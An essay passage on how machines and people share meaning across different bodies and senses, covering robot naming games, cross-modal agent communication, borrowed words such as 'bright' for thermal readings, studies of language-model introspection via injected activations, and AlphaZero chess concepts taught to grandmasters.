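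Robots can also agree on words when they map the world in entirely different ways. Lingodroids are mobile robots that make up words for places, and the first ones all had the same equipment. After hundreds of games, they agreed on the location of a named place to within 0.65 metres, on directions to within 10 degrees, and on distances to within 0.375 metres, according to the University of Queensland (2011).

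In *Communication between Lingodroids with different cognitive capabilities* (2013), Heath, Ball and colleagues gave two robots different sensors and different kinds of map. One recognised places by how they looked through a forward-facing camera and stored them as a network of connected locations. The other measured distances with a laser and built an occupancy grid, a floor plan divided into cells, each marked with the probability that something is in it. The robots met and exchanged words at various locations, and developed coherent vocabularies for the space around them.

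The two robots' maps look nothing alike, but both robots moved through the same building, so each could attach a word to the place where it heard it. Being in the same place let them identify what a word referred to, as pointing did in Talking Heads. Landau, Spelke and Gleitman studied a blind two-year-old who had a similar advantage, having learned a room by walking through it.

### One agent hears, the other sees

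A camera and a laser both measure where things are. Kira suspected that communication would be much harder between two robots whose senses had nothing in common, such as sound and vision. Naomi Pitzer and Daniela Mihai of the University of Southampton simulated this case. Their poster, *You See, I Hear* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2025), reports that agents with no sense in common needed longer, denser and more abstract messages than agents that shared one. *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2026) gives the details.

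In an experiment by Pitzer and Mihai, one agent, the sender, hears a sound that stands for a circle, square, triangle, heart, star or hexagon. It sends a string of zeros and ones to a receiver, which sees pictures of shapes and has to choose the right one. The receiver can reply to ask for more information, for up to ten exchanges. Each shape has its own type of sound wave, but the researchers chose the pairings arbitrarily, so the sound for a heart doesn't resemble its outline. In a comparison condition, both agents hear sounds. The researchers trained each pair together and rewarded correct choices.

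| Bits per message | Accuracy, one hears and one sees | Accuracy, both hear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 81% | 82% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 85% | 87% |

The agents did not choose the length of their messages. The claim that mixed pairs need longer messages rests mainly on the second row, because the difference is at most two percentage points in every other row. Three bits are enough to give each of the six shapes its own name, and five bits allow 32 different messages, so the mixed pair had more than enough. It seems to have had more trouble learning a good code when there were few messages to spare. The receiver in the mixed pairs was also less certain of its choices at every message length.

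The effect of a bit depended on the rest of the message, whereas in human phrases "red" contributes roughly the same thing to "red cup" and "red car". Pitzer and Mihai flipped single bits to find out what they stood for. When they switched on the last bit of a message for "heart", the receiver's accuracy dropped to the level of guessing. Yet that bit was normally off for the other shapes too, so being off couldn't have meant "heart" by itself. Bits depended on each other in this way whether or not the agents shared a sense, so the missing sense didn't cause it.

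The sender's messages also varied with the pitch of the sound, even when the receiver could only see. The information about pitch didn't help the receiver choose a picture. The agents could communicate about which shape was meant, but not about anything else the sender heard.

Pitzer and Mihai then gave a sender that had learned with a seeing partner a new partner that could hear. At first the new pair did no better than chance, with 9.2% correct, so sharing a sense did not help them until they had practised together. After 15 further passes through the training data they reached 75.4%, but adapting to the new partner lowered the sender's accuracy with its old one from 82.5% to 77.7%. After 100 passes, its accuracy was 84.2% with the new partner and 71.2% with the old one.

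### Agreement without a common reward

The same reward shaped both of Pitzer and Mihai's agents, so they could be seen as two halves of one network rather than two agents communicating. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, removed the shared reward. Their two agents look at differently cropped versions of the same photograph and exchange strings of five symbols. Each agent has its own fixed visual network, which turns the photograph into numbers.

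The listener compares the speaker's string, c*, with the string c that it would have used itself. It adopts the speaker's string with probability

r = min(1, p(h | c*) / p(h | c))

where h is the listener's own representation of the photograph and p(h | c) is how probable that representation is, given the string c. If the speaker's string fits what the listener sees at least as well as its own, the listener always adopts it. If it fits half as well, the listener adopts it half the time. The listener then learns to use the chosen string for such photographs, and the two swap roles.

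Ochiai and colleagues tested pairs of agents whose visual networks were identical, moderately different or very different. They measured similarity by how closely the two networks agreed on which photographs were alike, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Then they tested whether one agent could find the right photograph from the other's string, and the right string from a photograph.

| Visual networks | Similarity | Right string found | Right photograph found |
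|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 92.3% | 75.5% |
| Larger and smaller version of one type | 0.42 | 87.6% | 62.0% |
| Two different types | 0.07 | 59.0% | 35.5% |

The last column is the better measure, because in a control experiment, agents that adopted strings at random still found the right string 47.8% of the time but found the right photograph only 10% of the time, which is chance.

Communication therefore worsens gradually as the agents' perception diverges. Moderately different agents shared 39% fewer strings than identical ones, but each string was about as specific as those of identical agents. Very different agents shared far fewer, and each string covered a broader mixture of objects. Their vocabulary also fit one agent's perception better, so that agent understood its partner better (70.3%) than the partner understood it (47.7%). The results come from three runs per condition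 on one collection of photographs, and the visual networks were all trained on images. They don't show how much worse communication would get if the agents' senses differed more.

The listener's check was essential. When agents adopted every string they received, they agreed with each other quite well, but they used only three or four different strings for everything, compared with about 91 when they checked. Agreement was also a poor sign of successful communication in Chai and colleagues' naming game when the robot replied "Got it" to names it had not learned.

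### Picking up a cup with a suction cup

All of these words are for things, places and qualities, but words for actions seem to depend more directly on the body. A robot told to "pick up the cup" can grip the handle or pinch the wall if it has a gripper with two fingers, or wrap its hand around the side if the hand is humanlike. If it has a suction cup, it needs a smooth patch where it can form a seal, so it can't lift the cup by its open top.

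Pezzulo and colleagues' transition model, P(s′ | s, a), can describe what the robots have in common. All three start from a state s in which the cup is on the table and aim for a state s′ in which they are holding it in the air, and only the action a differs. Someone who says "pick up" usually cares about s′, so the robots can understand the phrase as the speaker does even if they can't move the same way.

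Other verbs describe the movement itself. The gripper and the hand can pinch a cup, but the suction cup has nothing to pinch with. Both the gripper and the suction robot can handle a cup "gently", but in different ways. The gripper can squeeze less, but a weaker vacuum might drop the cup, so the suction robot would do better to move slowly.

Engineers who want one control program, or policy, to run several kinds of robot can use this division. In a common design, one network processes the camera images and the instruction for all the robots, and each body has its own final stage that produces movements. The robots can share knowledge of which object "the cup" refers to, where it should end up, and in what order to do the steps of a longer task. Each body has to learn for itself where to touch the cup, how much force to use and how its sensors register slipping. A robot that has mastered the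 shared part can still fail. Xu and Wu's robots, for instance, did better when the arm returned to its starting position between commands.

Each robot must also learn what its body cannot pick up. A suction cup can lift a pane of glass lying flat, which a small gripper can't grasp, but it can't lift a woollen hat. The three robots would classify different kitchen objects as things they can pick up. Someone who has worked with one robot would have wrong expectations of the next, and the new robot would need to tell them so.

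People can more easily give a robot feedback on "pick up" than on many descriptive words, because anyone can see whether a cup has left the table, whatever the robot's body is like. For "pinch", a person would have to judge the movement, which is much harder when the robot's body is unlike their own.

### What took the place of a shared body

Every successful pair could refer to the same objects or places. Talking Heads agents looked at the same board, Lingodroids met in the same building, and Ochiai and colleagues' agents received the same photograph. Where the senses did not overlap, the researchers linked them by deciding which sound went with which shape.

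Most pairs also had a task and some way to find out whether they had succeeded, such as pointing or a reward, but these were less essential. Kira's robots, which already had matching categories, worked out their translation just by observing the same things. Ochiai and colleagues' listeners could check a string only against their own view. Feedback mattered more in Steels and Belpaeme's simulation, where agents had to develop categories and words together. Without feedback from a partner, the ten agents each developed their own colour system instead of a common one.

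The partners had much else in common, as in the hypothetical game with colour and heat. They followed the same script, usually learned by the same method, and treated the world as made up of separate objects. But they did not need the same senses or body, at least for a small vocabulary of things both could detect in some way.

Unlike these partners, people already have a complete language and will not relearn their colours for a robot, so the machine would have to do most of the adapting. Pitzer and Mihai's sender adapted to a new partner, but only after repeated practice on thousands of examples, which few people would sit through. A machine that already knows a human language could instead describe an unfamiliar sensor reading in existing words and let the person ask what it means.

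## Human words borrowed for non-human senses and states

English has no word for much of what a machine's sensors detect, so the machine, or the engineer who writes its messages, has to borrow one. A borrowed term is an existing human word applied to a sense, state or concept outside its usual meaning. People also borrow words. They call a cheese sharp, and Kelli, a blind three-year-old, used "look" for exploring with her hands. The listener has to work out which parts of the usual meaning still apply.

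### What "bright" means on a thermal camera

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation. All objects give off this radiation, and an object gives off more as it gets hotter. The camera's software often shows the readings as a grey picture in which hotter things look paler, so a robot with such a camera might tell someone there is a bright patch on the wall. How well the person understands this depends on which of their beliefs about bright things also hold for hot ones.

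| What people expect of bright things | Does it hold in the thermal picture? |
|---|---|
| If A is brighter than B, and B than C, then A is brighter than C | Yes |
| A bright thing stands out against a dim background | Yes, like a cat on a cold pavement |
| It goes dark when somebody switches off the light | No, a warm wall looks the same at midnight |
| It lights up whatever is next to it | Hardly, because most surfaces reflect little infrared |
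| A dark shape beside an object is its shadow and moves with it | No, the cool patch under a parked car remains after the car has left |

When an AI uses "bright" to mean hot, the word still conveys order and contrast, which is enough for many tasks. Someone who hears that the wall gets brighter towards the ceiling can work out where the heat is collecting, provided they know what "bright" means here. If they don't, they may look for a lamp. They may also mistake a bright handprint for paint, when it is heat left by someone leaning on the wall and will soon fade.

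The machine that read "red" as "hot" in the earlier example relied on a link that happened to hold among certain objects. "Bright" is a safer loan, because the camera's software applies the same rule to every reading. But even the order can mislead, since the camera measures radiation and "hot" is an inference from it. The radiation leaving a surface is roughly

M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴

where T is the temperature of the surface and Tₛ that of its surroundings, both in kelvins, and σ is a physical constant. The emissivity ε runs from 0 for a perfect mirror to 1 for a perfect emitter. Take a polished kettle of boiling water (ε = 0.1, 100 °C) and a painted mug (ε = 0.95, 40 °C) in a room at 20 °C. The kettle sends out about 487 watts per square metre and the mug about 539. A real camera picks up only part of the infrared, so its figures would differ, but the kettle would still look darker. A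 person who takes "darker" to mean "cooler" may burn their hand, and the robot will have reported its reading correctly.

### A belt that points north

People can also gain a sense that their language has no word for. The feelSpace belt contains a compass and a ring of small motors, and the motor that faces north vibrates against the wearer's waist. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, König, Schumann and colleagues (2016) had nine people wear the belt all their waking hours for seven weeks. The wearers and five people without belts spent about an hour and a half a day finding their way around outdoors.

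The training had no clear effect on behaviour. The participants followed winding paths while memorising numbers, then had to walk back to the start. Before the training, both groups did slightly worse with the belt switched on. Afterwards the wearers did slightly better with it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* cites another study in which the belt helped blind people point back to where they had started.

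The brain measurements are hard to interpret. On the first night of training, the wearers had more REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most, than before the study. König and colleagues had predicted this as a sign that the wearers were learning a skill. They had also predicted stronger brain waves between 12 and 16 hertz during sleep, but the waves became weaker, which they attributed to the processing of sensation and movement. Brain scans after seven weeks showed less activity in areas that plan movement, and switching on the belt no longer changed activity in one of the areas that process touch. But the changes in the wearers' scans did not differ significantly from those in the other group's, so the outdoor training, or doing the same task in the scanner twice, may have caused them.

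The clearest evidence is what the wearers said. In an analysis by Kai Kaspar and colleagues, eight of the nine reported a new sense of space, while nobody in the other group did. "Space is getting wider and deeper," one wearer said in the sixth week, adding that it now included landmarks out of sight. Another compared the signal to a pointer towards the university or the desk at home. A third felt more secure always knowing where north was. They did not report perceiving a magnetic field, although that is what the compass detects.

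"Wider" is a borrowed word here, like "bright" for heat. It meant that more of the surroundings seemed present to the wearer, though distances hadn't grown and the wearer couldn't see any farther.

Even the obvious word, "vibration", described the wearers' experience poorly. The weekly questionnaire included one statement that the wearer perceived the signal as vibration and another that they perceived it as something different. A statistical analysis put both in the same group, with the same sign, so unless the researchers had reversed the scoring of one, wearers who agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with the other. "Aware" was also hard to interpret. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* reports that wearers stopped noticing the vibration, and one of König and colleagues' wearers said the same in week six. Yet the group's ratings of how consciously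 they perceived the belt rose over the weeks. People may have used "aware" sometimes for the buzzing and sometimes for the direction.

König and colleagues chose highly motivated people who were good at describing experiences. The wearers knew they were supposed to be acquiring something, so expectation may have contributed to their reports. The belt gives its wearer only a direction, and in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, the experimenters set it to signal an arbitrary "virtual north" instead of the real one.

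People with small magnets implanted in their fingertips describe magnetic fields in words borrowed from touch. According to *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, they compare the field around a power transformer to an invisible bubble, whose shape they can find by moving a hand around it. The comparison conveys the field's shape and edge, but presumably not a bubble's other properties, such as popping. Listeners who still don't understand can try the sense themselves, at least in the case of the belt, but they can't try a machine's internal states.

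### What a thermostat believes

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended the use of mental words for machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes something when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people predict, repair or improve the machine. His simplest example was a thermostat, which he said can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. In his account, it has no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs or even whether the heating is on.

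McCarthy listed what carries over and what doesn't when "believes" is applied to a machine, as the table above does for "bright". He admitted that nobody needs the word to understand a thermostat, but it becomes useful with machines whose workings people know only in part. The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs misses what distinguishes minds from everything else. This is a strong objection if the aim is to explain minds, but it matters less if the aim is to predict what a thermostat will do.

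Three years before McCarthy's paper, Drew McDermott warned AI researchers about "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, he wrote, may fool a lot of people, starting with himself. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. He thought that the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, had by itself caused needless excitement.

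McCarthy and McDermott disagree less than they seem to. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to machines based on what they do, and McDermott objected to programmers choosing names before they have any such evidence. A careful programmer could give part of a program a meaningless name, such as G0034, and rename it once the program's behavior justifies a better one.

Once a word is in general use, however, few listeners know what evidence it rests on. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Christina Nobre describe how AI and brain science have borrowed words from each other. In psychology, "attention" means giving priority to the signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing. In a language model, it is a calculation of how much weight to give each word in a text when processing another word. Neuroscientists speak of the brain's "encoding", "channels" and "capacity" as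 if it were a computer. Floridi and Nobre think this borrowing makes minds and machines seem more like each other.

The word "hallucination" shows how a borrowed word can cause a practical mistake. People who hallucinate usually perceive things normally the rest of the time, so a listener may infer that a model that hallucinates has a temporary fault. But a language model produces false statements by the same process as true ones, and no internal signal marks the switch from one to the other.

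Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, examined the words "knows" and "believes" in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). When a model completes a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong", it has found the words most likely to come next in human writing. We also expect a person who "believes" something to distinguish what is true from what people tend to write, and to change their mind when evidence shows they are wrong. Shanahan accepts "knows" as shorthand, just as people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. He fears that listeners will take the word literally when a machine uses language so fluently.

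His criticism applied to a bare model that only continues text, and he allowed that a model connected to other systems might come closer to having beliefs. Today's coding agents run a program, read the error message and change their answer, which is part of what "believes" implies. But an agent without lasting memory will make the same mistake in its next conversation, which would surprise someone who had been told that it "learned" something.

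Correcting people's beliefs may not change how they talk. Macrine (2026) observes in *The Embodied Hijack* that people still say a system knows or wants something even when they know it has no inner life. These words may be as harmless as when people use them about a phone, or people may be more influenced by them than they think.

### Words that models use about themselves

A language model can also borrow human words itself. Horvath (2026), in *Words, Spaces and Generative AI*, discusses a chapter by Alexander Bie and Mark Grimshaw-Aagaard, who hold that AI systems have "inherited phenomenology". Phenomenology is the study of what experience is like from the inside. In their view, these systems learn from human-made data, which contain concepts and classifications that people formed with human bodies. A model can thus write that a decision weighs on it without ever having carried anything.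 Horvath adds that a machine has a different kind of body, so moving from human to machine embodiment takes a complex translation, especially with robots.

"Inherited phenomenology" is itself a borrowed term, and it is too strong. On Horvath's account, models inherit people's way of classifying things. "Phenomenology" suggests that they also inherit experience, which Horvath's argument does not establish. The account still gives reason to expect that models will describe themselves much as people would, and in much the same words as each other, whatever is going on inside them.

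In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), researchers asked models to describe their current state in five adjectives. After a prompt to focus on its own processing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose words including "attentive" and "self-aware", and other models chose similar ones. After a prompt about history, Claude chose "informative" and "historical". The second list seems to describe the topic more than any state of the model, and the same could be true of the first.

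*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) compared models' words with their activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. During long self-examinations, three leading models all used words like "shimmer", "resonance" and "loop". In a Llama model, use of "loop" correlated with repetitive activations. A Qwen model also wrote "loop", but the words that correlated with its activations were "mirror" and "expand", and they matched a different measure. A person who had learned from Llama what "loop" indicates would therefore misread Qwen. The researchers did not correct for the length of the text because, they argued, deeper self-examination produces longer answers. But a longer answer has room for more of these words, and might also have different activations for unrelated reasons.

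*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes "human projective introspection", in which people interpret what a system says about itself through their own experience. They supply the feeling themselves, which makes the system's words sound like testimony.

### Checking the reports against the activations

To find out whether a report depends on the state it describes, researchers need to know the state independently. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, arranged this by putting the state there himself. He recorded a Claude model's activations as it responded to a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that represents dust. He then added it to the model's activations h while the model answered a different question:

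h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The question was whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. ("Thought" is of course borrowed too.)

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and place in the network. It had to report the injection before writing the word, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. Lindsey warns that the rest of a report may be invented. When he injected "dust", for example, Opus 4.1 also wrote about dryness and fine particles, and the experiment can't show whether these words described anything in the model.

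The model's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had recognised anything.

Other researchers repeated the test on models whose activations anyone can inspect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500. The table gives the results for each model at its best layers or at one chosen setting.

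| Study | Model | Reported an injection when there was one | Also named it correctly | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
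| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The two Gemma rows suggest that a model's failure to report an injection is weak evidence that it detected nothing. Training models to refuse some requests also seems to teach them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the pattern of activation behind refusals, Gemma reported far more of the injections. Before any such training, though, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports were worthless. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving a smaller Qwen model a text arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives.

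Models are much worse at identifying what was injected. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is odd without detecting what it is, and then guess. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got more informative answers. When their model chose among nine concepts, its answers carried up to 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which one had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection makes a model more likely to say the injected word whether or not it has recognised anything.

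Some of the "yes" answers are not about the model's state. At one setting, Qwen said after an injection that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported its own injection more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a real effect at that setting. At many other layers, Qwen said that a different model had received an injection just as often as it said that it had received one itself.

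Applying the word "see" to a model is no safer than applying "think". In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers injected concepts into models that had also been given a picture, and the models often reported that the concept was visible in the picture. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes more generally that models cannot reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input. The models may have detected only an anomaly, which is much less than what a person means by noticing a thought.

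A state can also influence a model without showing up in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. With the questioning methods the researchers tried, the model reported pain no more often than under matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. They could train it to name the state without error. After that training, "pain" reliably labels a pattern of activation, but nobody knows whether the model feels pain when the pattern is active.

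*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by asking a model where in a text the injection occurred. The answer is a position, so the researchers can mark it right or wrong without interpreting a description.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

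A model that raises no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, so even a clean record is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose something unusual happens inside the model in 1 conversation out of 100, and it reports this 20% of the time. In 10,000 conversations it would make 20 correct reports and, at a false-alarm rate of 3%, 297 wrong ones, so only 6% of its reports would be true. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about two-thirds would be true. A user who reads that a model "noticed something odd" needs to know the false-alarm rate, and dozens of trials aren't enough to establish it.

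### Keep, redefine or replace

A writer can report Lindsey's result in three ways. They can keep the borrowed words and say that the model detected an injected thought. They can redefine the words, explaining that "detected" means the model's output reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about a fifth of the trials with an injection and in none of those without. Or they can replace the words and describe how adding v to h changed the output.

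Keeping the human words is easiest for readers, but they also apply everything else they know about noticing thoughts. Replacing the words, as McDermott did with G0034, prevents the right inferences as well as the wrong ones. Few people would guess from the formula that a model might warn them of tampering. Some researchers instead coin a new word, which readers then have to learn.

Openly redefining a human word looks like the best compromise, as long as readers remember the definition. Wellner, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Need to Redefine Human Traits*, goes further and proposes rethinking human capacities such as attention and imagination in light of how people interact with AI. That might stop people from treating the machine version as a copy of the human one, but the same word would then have an old and a new meaning for humans as well. Readers can also easily miss a definition.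 *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) borrows the name of the sense by which people feel where their limbs are, and someone who sees only the title has to guess what corresponds to limbs in a language model.

Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can change the vocabulary by decree, but they expect meanings to shift as people learn more. Their example is "horsepower". James Watt measured how fast horses did work, fixed the unit at 550 foot-pounds per second and used it to sell steam engines, and nobody now takes the word to mean that an engine is like a horse. However, "horsepower" had an advantage over "believes" because only the rate of work carried over from horse to engine, and buyers could measure it.

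Borrowing a human word therefore helps when the listener relies on a part of its meaning that carries over, and can find out if it doesn't. A firefighter who hears that one end of a room is brighter only needs to know which end is hotter, and will soon feel whether the report was right. A friend who hears the belt's wearers describe wider space can try the belt. Borrowing hides a difference when the listener relies on a part of the meaning that was lost and never gets corrected. Of the cases here, models' reports about themselves carry the most risk of this, because only someone with access to the activations can check them.

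When an AI describes its senses or states in human words, the listener can often ask about something they can check instead. If a robot calls a kettle dark, the person can ask whether the kettle is made of polished metal. If a model writes that it feels uneasy about a plan, the person can ask which step is likely to fail, then check that step without deciding whether the model feels anything.

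## New words for concepts that only the machine has

Borrowing a word works when the listener already has a concept close to the one the speaker means. But a machine may have concepts that people lack, and there may be no suitable word to borrow for them. The best evidence for such concepts comes from chess, where machines have outplayed the strongest people for decades and anyone can test whether an idea is sound.

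### A queen that retreats

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network assesses each position and suggests moves, and a search program explores the lines of play that could follow. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside this network for ideas that human players didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

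They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each unit in a layer of the network. To find v, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with a clearly worse line that it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of the worse one. Then v has to satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In other words, the concept must be at least as present throughout the good line as in the bad one. If the concept is something to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. The method also favours lists that consist mostly of zeros, so that v captures one idea and not a mixture of several.

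Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations of 0.8 and 0.3 in the good line and 0.2 and 0.5 in the bad one. The list (1, 0) satisfies the condition because 0.8 is more than 0.2, but (0, 1) fails because 0.3 is less than 0.5.

Most of the lists that Schut and colleagues found were no use for teaching. For each one, they collected example positions and used them to train a second program that had not learned the concept. If this program didn't get better at similar positions, they dropped the concept, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and kept only concepts that contained information specific to AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 were both teachable and new.

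"New" here means missing from a collection of recorded games. A grandmaster could have thought of the same idea and never played it.

Schut and colleagues give an example in a revised version of the paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack an exposed black king, and most players would capture a piece with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan gives Black time to recover, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and add that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

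### What four grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters in the study have all won a world title in classical, blitz or women's chess. They first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Correct afterwards |
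|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player improved by one puzzle. All four players improved, but if each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in one of every 16 such studies, on average.

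The study had no control group, and the last puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts. A player who notices that AlphaZero's answer is seldom the obvious attack will start looking for quiet moves, and will find more of them. To test for this, another group of grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts before trying the same final puzzles. Half of each group could also do the two sets of puzzles in the opposite order, in case one set is easier. In the 2025 version, Schut and colleagues claim only that the results "suggest an improvement".

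The players' comments indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. It is less clear that they acquired a new concept. According to Schut and colleagues, the discovered concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against human principles. Human players learn which ideas belong in which positions, and AlphaZero never picked up those habits. A grandmaster who sees the queen retreat may therefore learn a new use for an idea they already had.

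In either case, the players partly learned AlphaZero's view of chess without sharing an upbringing with it or having a word for what they were learning. But they shared the board, the rules and the aim of the game with it, and they knew enough chess to see a pattern in a handful of positions. Schut and colleagues chose top players for this knowledge, and they think other fields may need new language.

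### Two overlapping sets of concepts

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, also helped write the main argument for inventing such language. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, H and M. Their example of a concept that only machines have is whatever lay behind the program AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game.

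Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect differences even between the concepts that humans and machines seem to share. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a marked word, such as "sentiment-M", as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out yet. McDermott's label G0034 served the same purpose, but "sentiment-M" also gives readers a hint of the meaning.

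They also think a new word should be neither too specific nor too general. Hardly anyone would use a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to everything and so gives the listener almost no information. Research on neural networks has similar extremes. Some researchers trace the individual calculations, which are too detailed to talk about, while others test only the finished answers, which don't show how the network arrived at them. A good new word would name something in between, such as a pattern that recurs in many situations and helps people predict what the model will do.

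This is a sensible aim, but a network's workings may not divide into pieces of a convenient size. Of the candidate chess concepts, 97.6% failed the teaching test. That is a reason for caution, although many of them may have been accidents of the search method rather than concepts.

### Will larger models close the gap?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer the objection that nobody needs new words because machines will think more like us as they grow. Within a few years, language models went from barely managing a coherent paragraph to writing poems and computer code. If that continues, H and M might eventually overlap completely.

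They reply that some differences seem hard to eliminate. A meaningless change to one word in a prompt can still alter a model's answer drastically, and people can't explain why. They also expect the gap to widen once machines surpass us, because such machines will by definition do things we don't know how to do.

The second reply reaches its conclusion too quickly. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman skill: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. People could learn something only from the last two. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division, but people don't need a new concept to understand what it does.

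Chess gives mixed evidence on whether machines form the same concepts as people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in the trained network, even though nothing in its training encouraged humanlike play. So a machine can arrive at many of our concepts just by working on the same problem. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

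Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". But they compared layers within one network, and the objection is about what happens as networks grow. The network may also have used a human concept in an earlier layer, even if the concept is hard to detect in a late one. Together, the two studies suggest that a strong chess network learns much of what people know, and also some things they don't. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts probably overlap with ours more than AlphaZero's do, but that is no reason to expect the concepts we don't share to disappear.

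### Why not use a longer description?

A second objection is that existing words are enough. People often extend their knowledge by combining familiar words, so a long enough description might convey any machine concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible, but think it would make conversation very cumbersome. A speaker without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time, and could never form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Similarly, chess players say "fork" or "pin" instead of explaining the attack each time.

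On this view, new words are an important convenience. The pair who settled on "scary rodent" as their name for an odd basket had already managed with longer descriptions.

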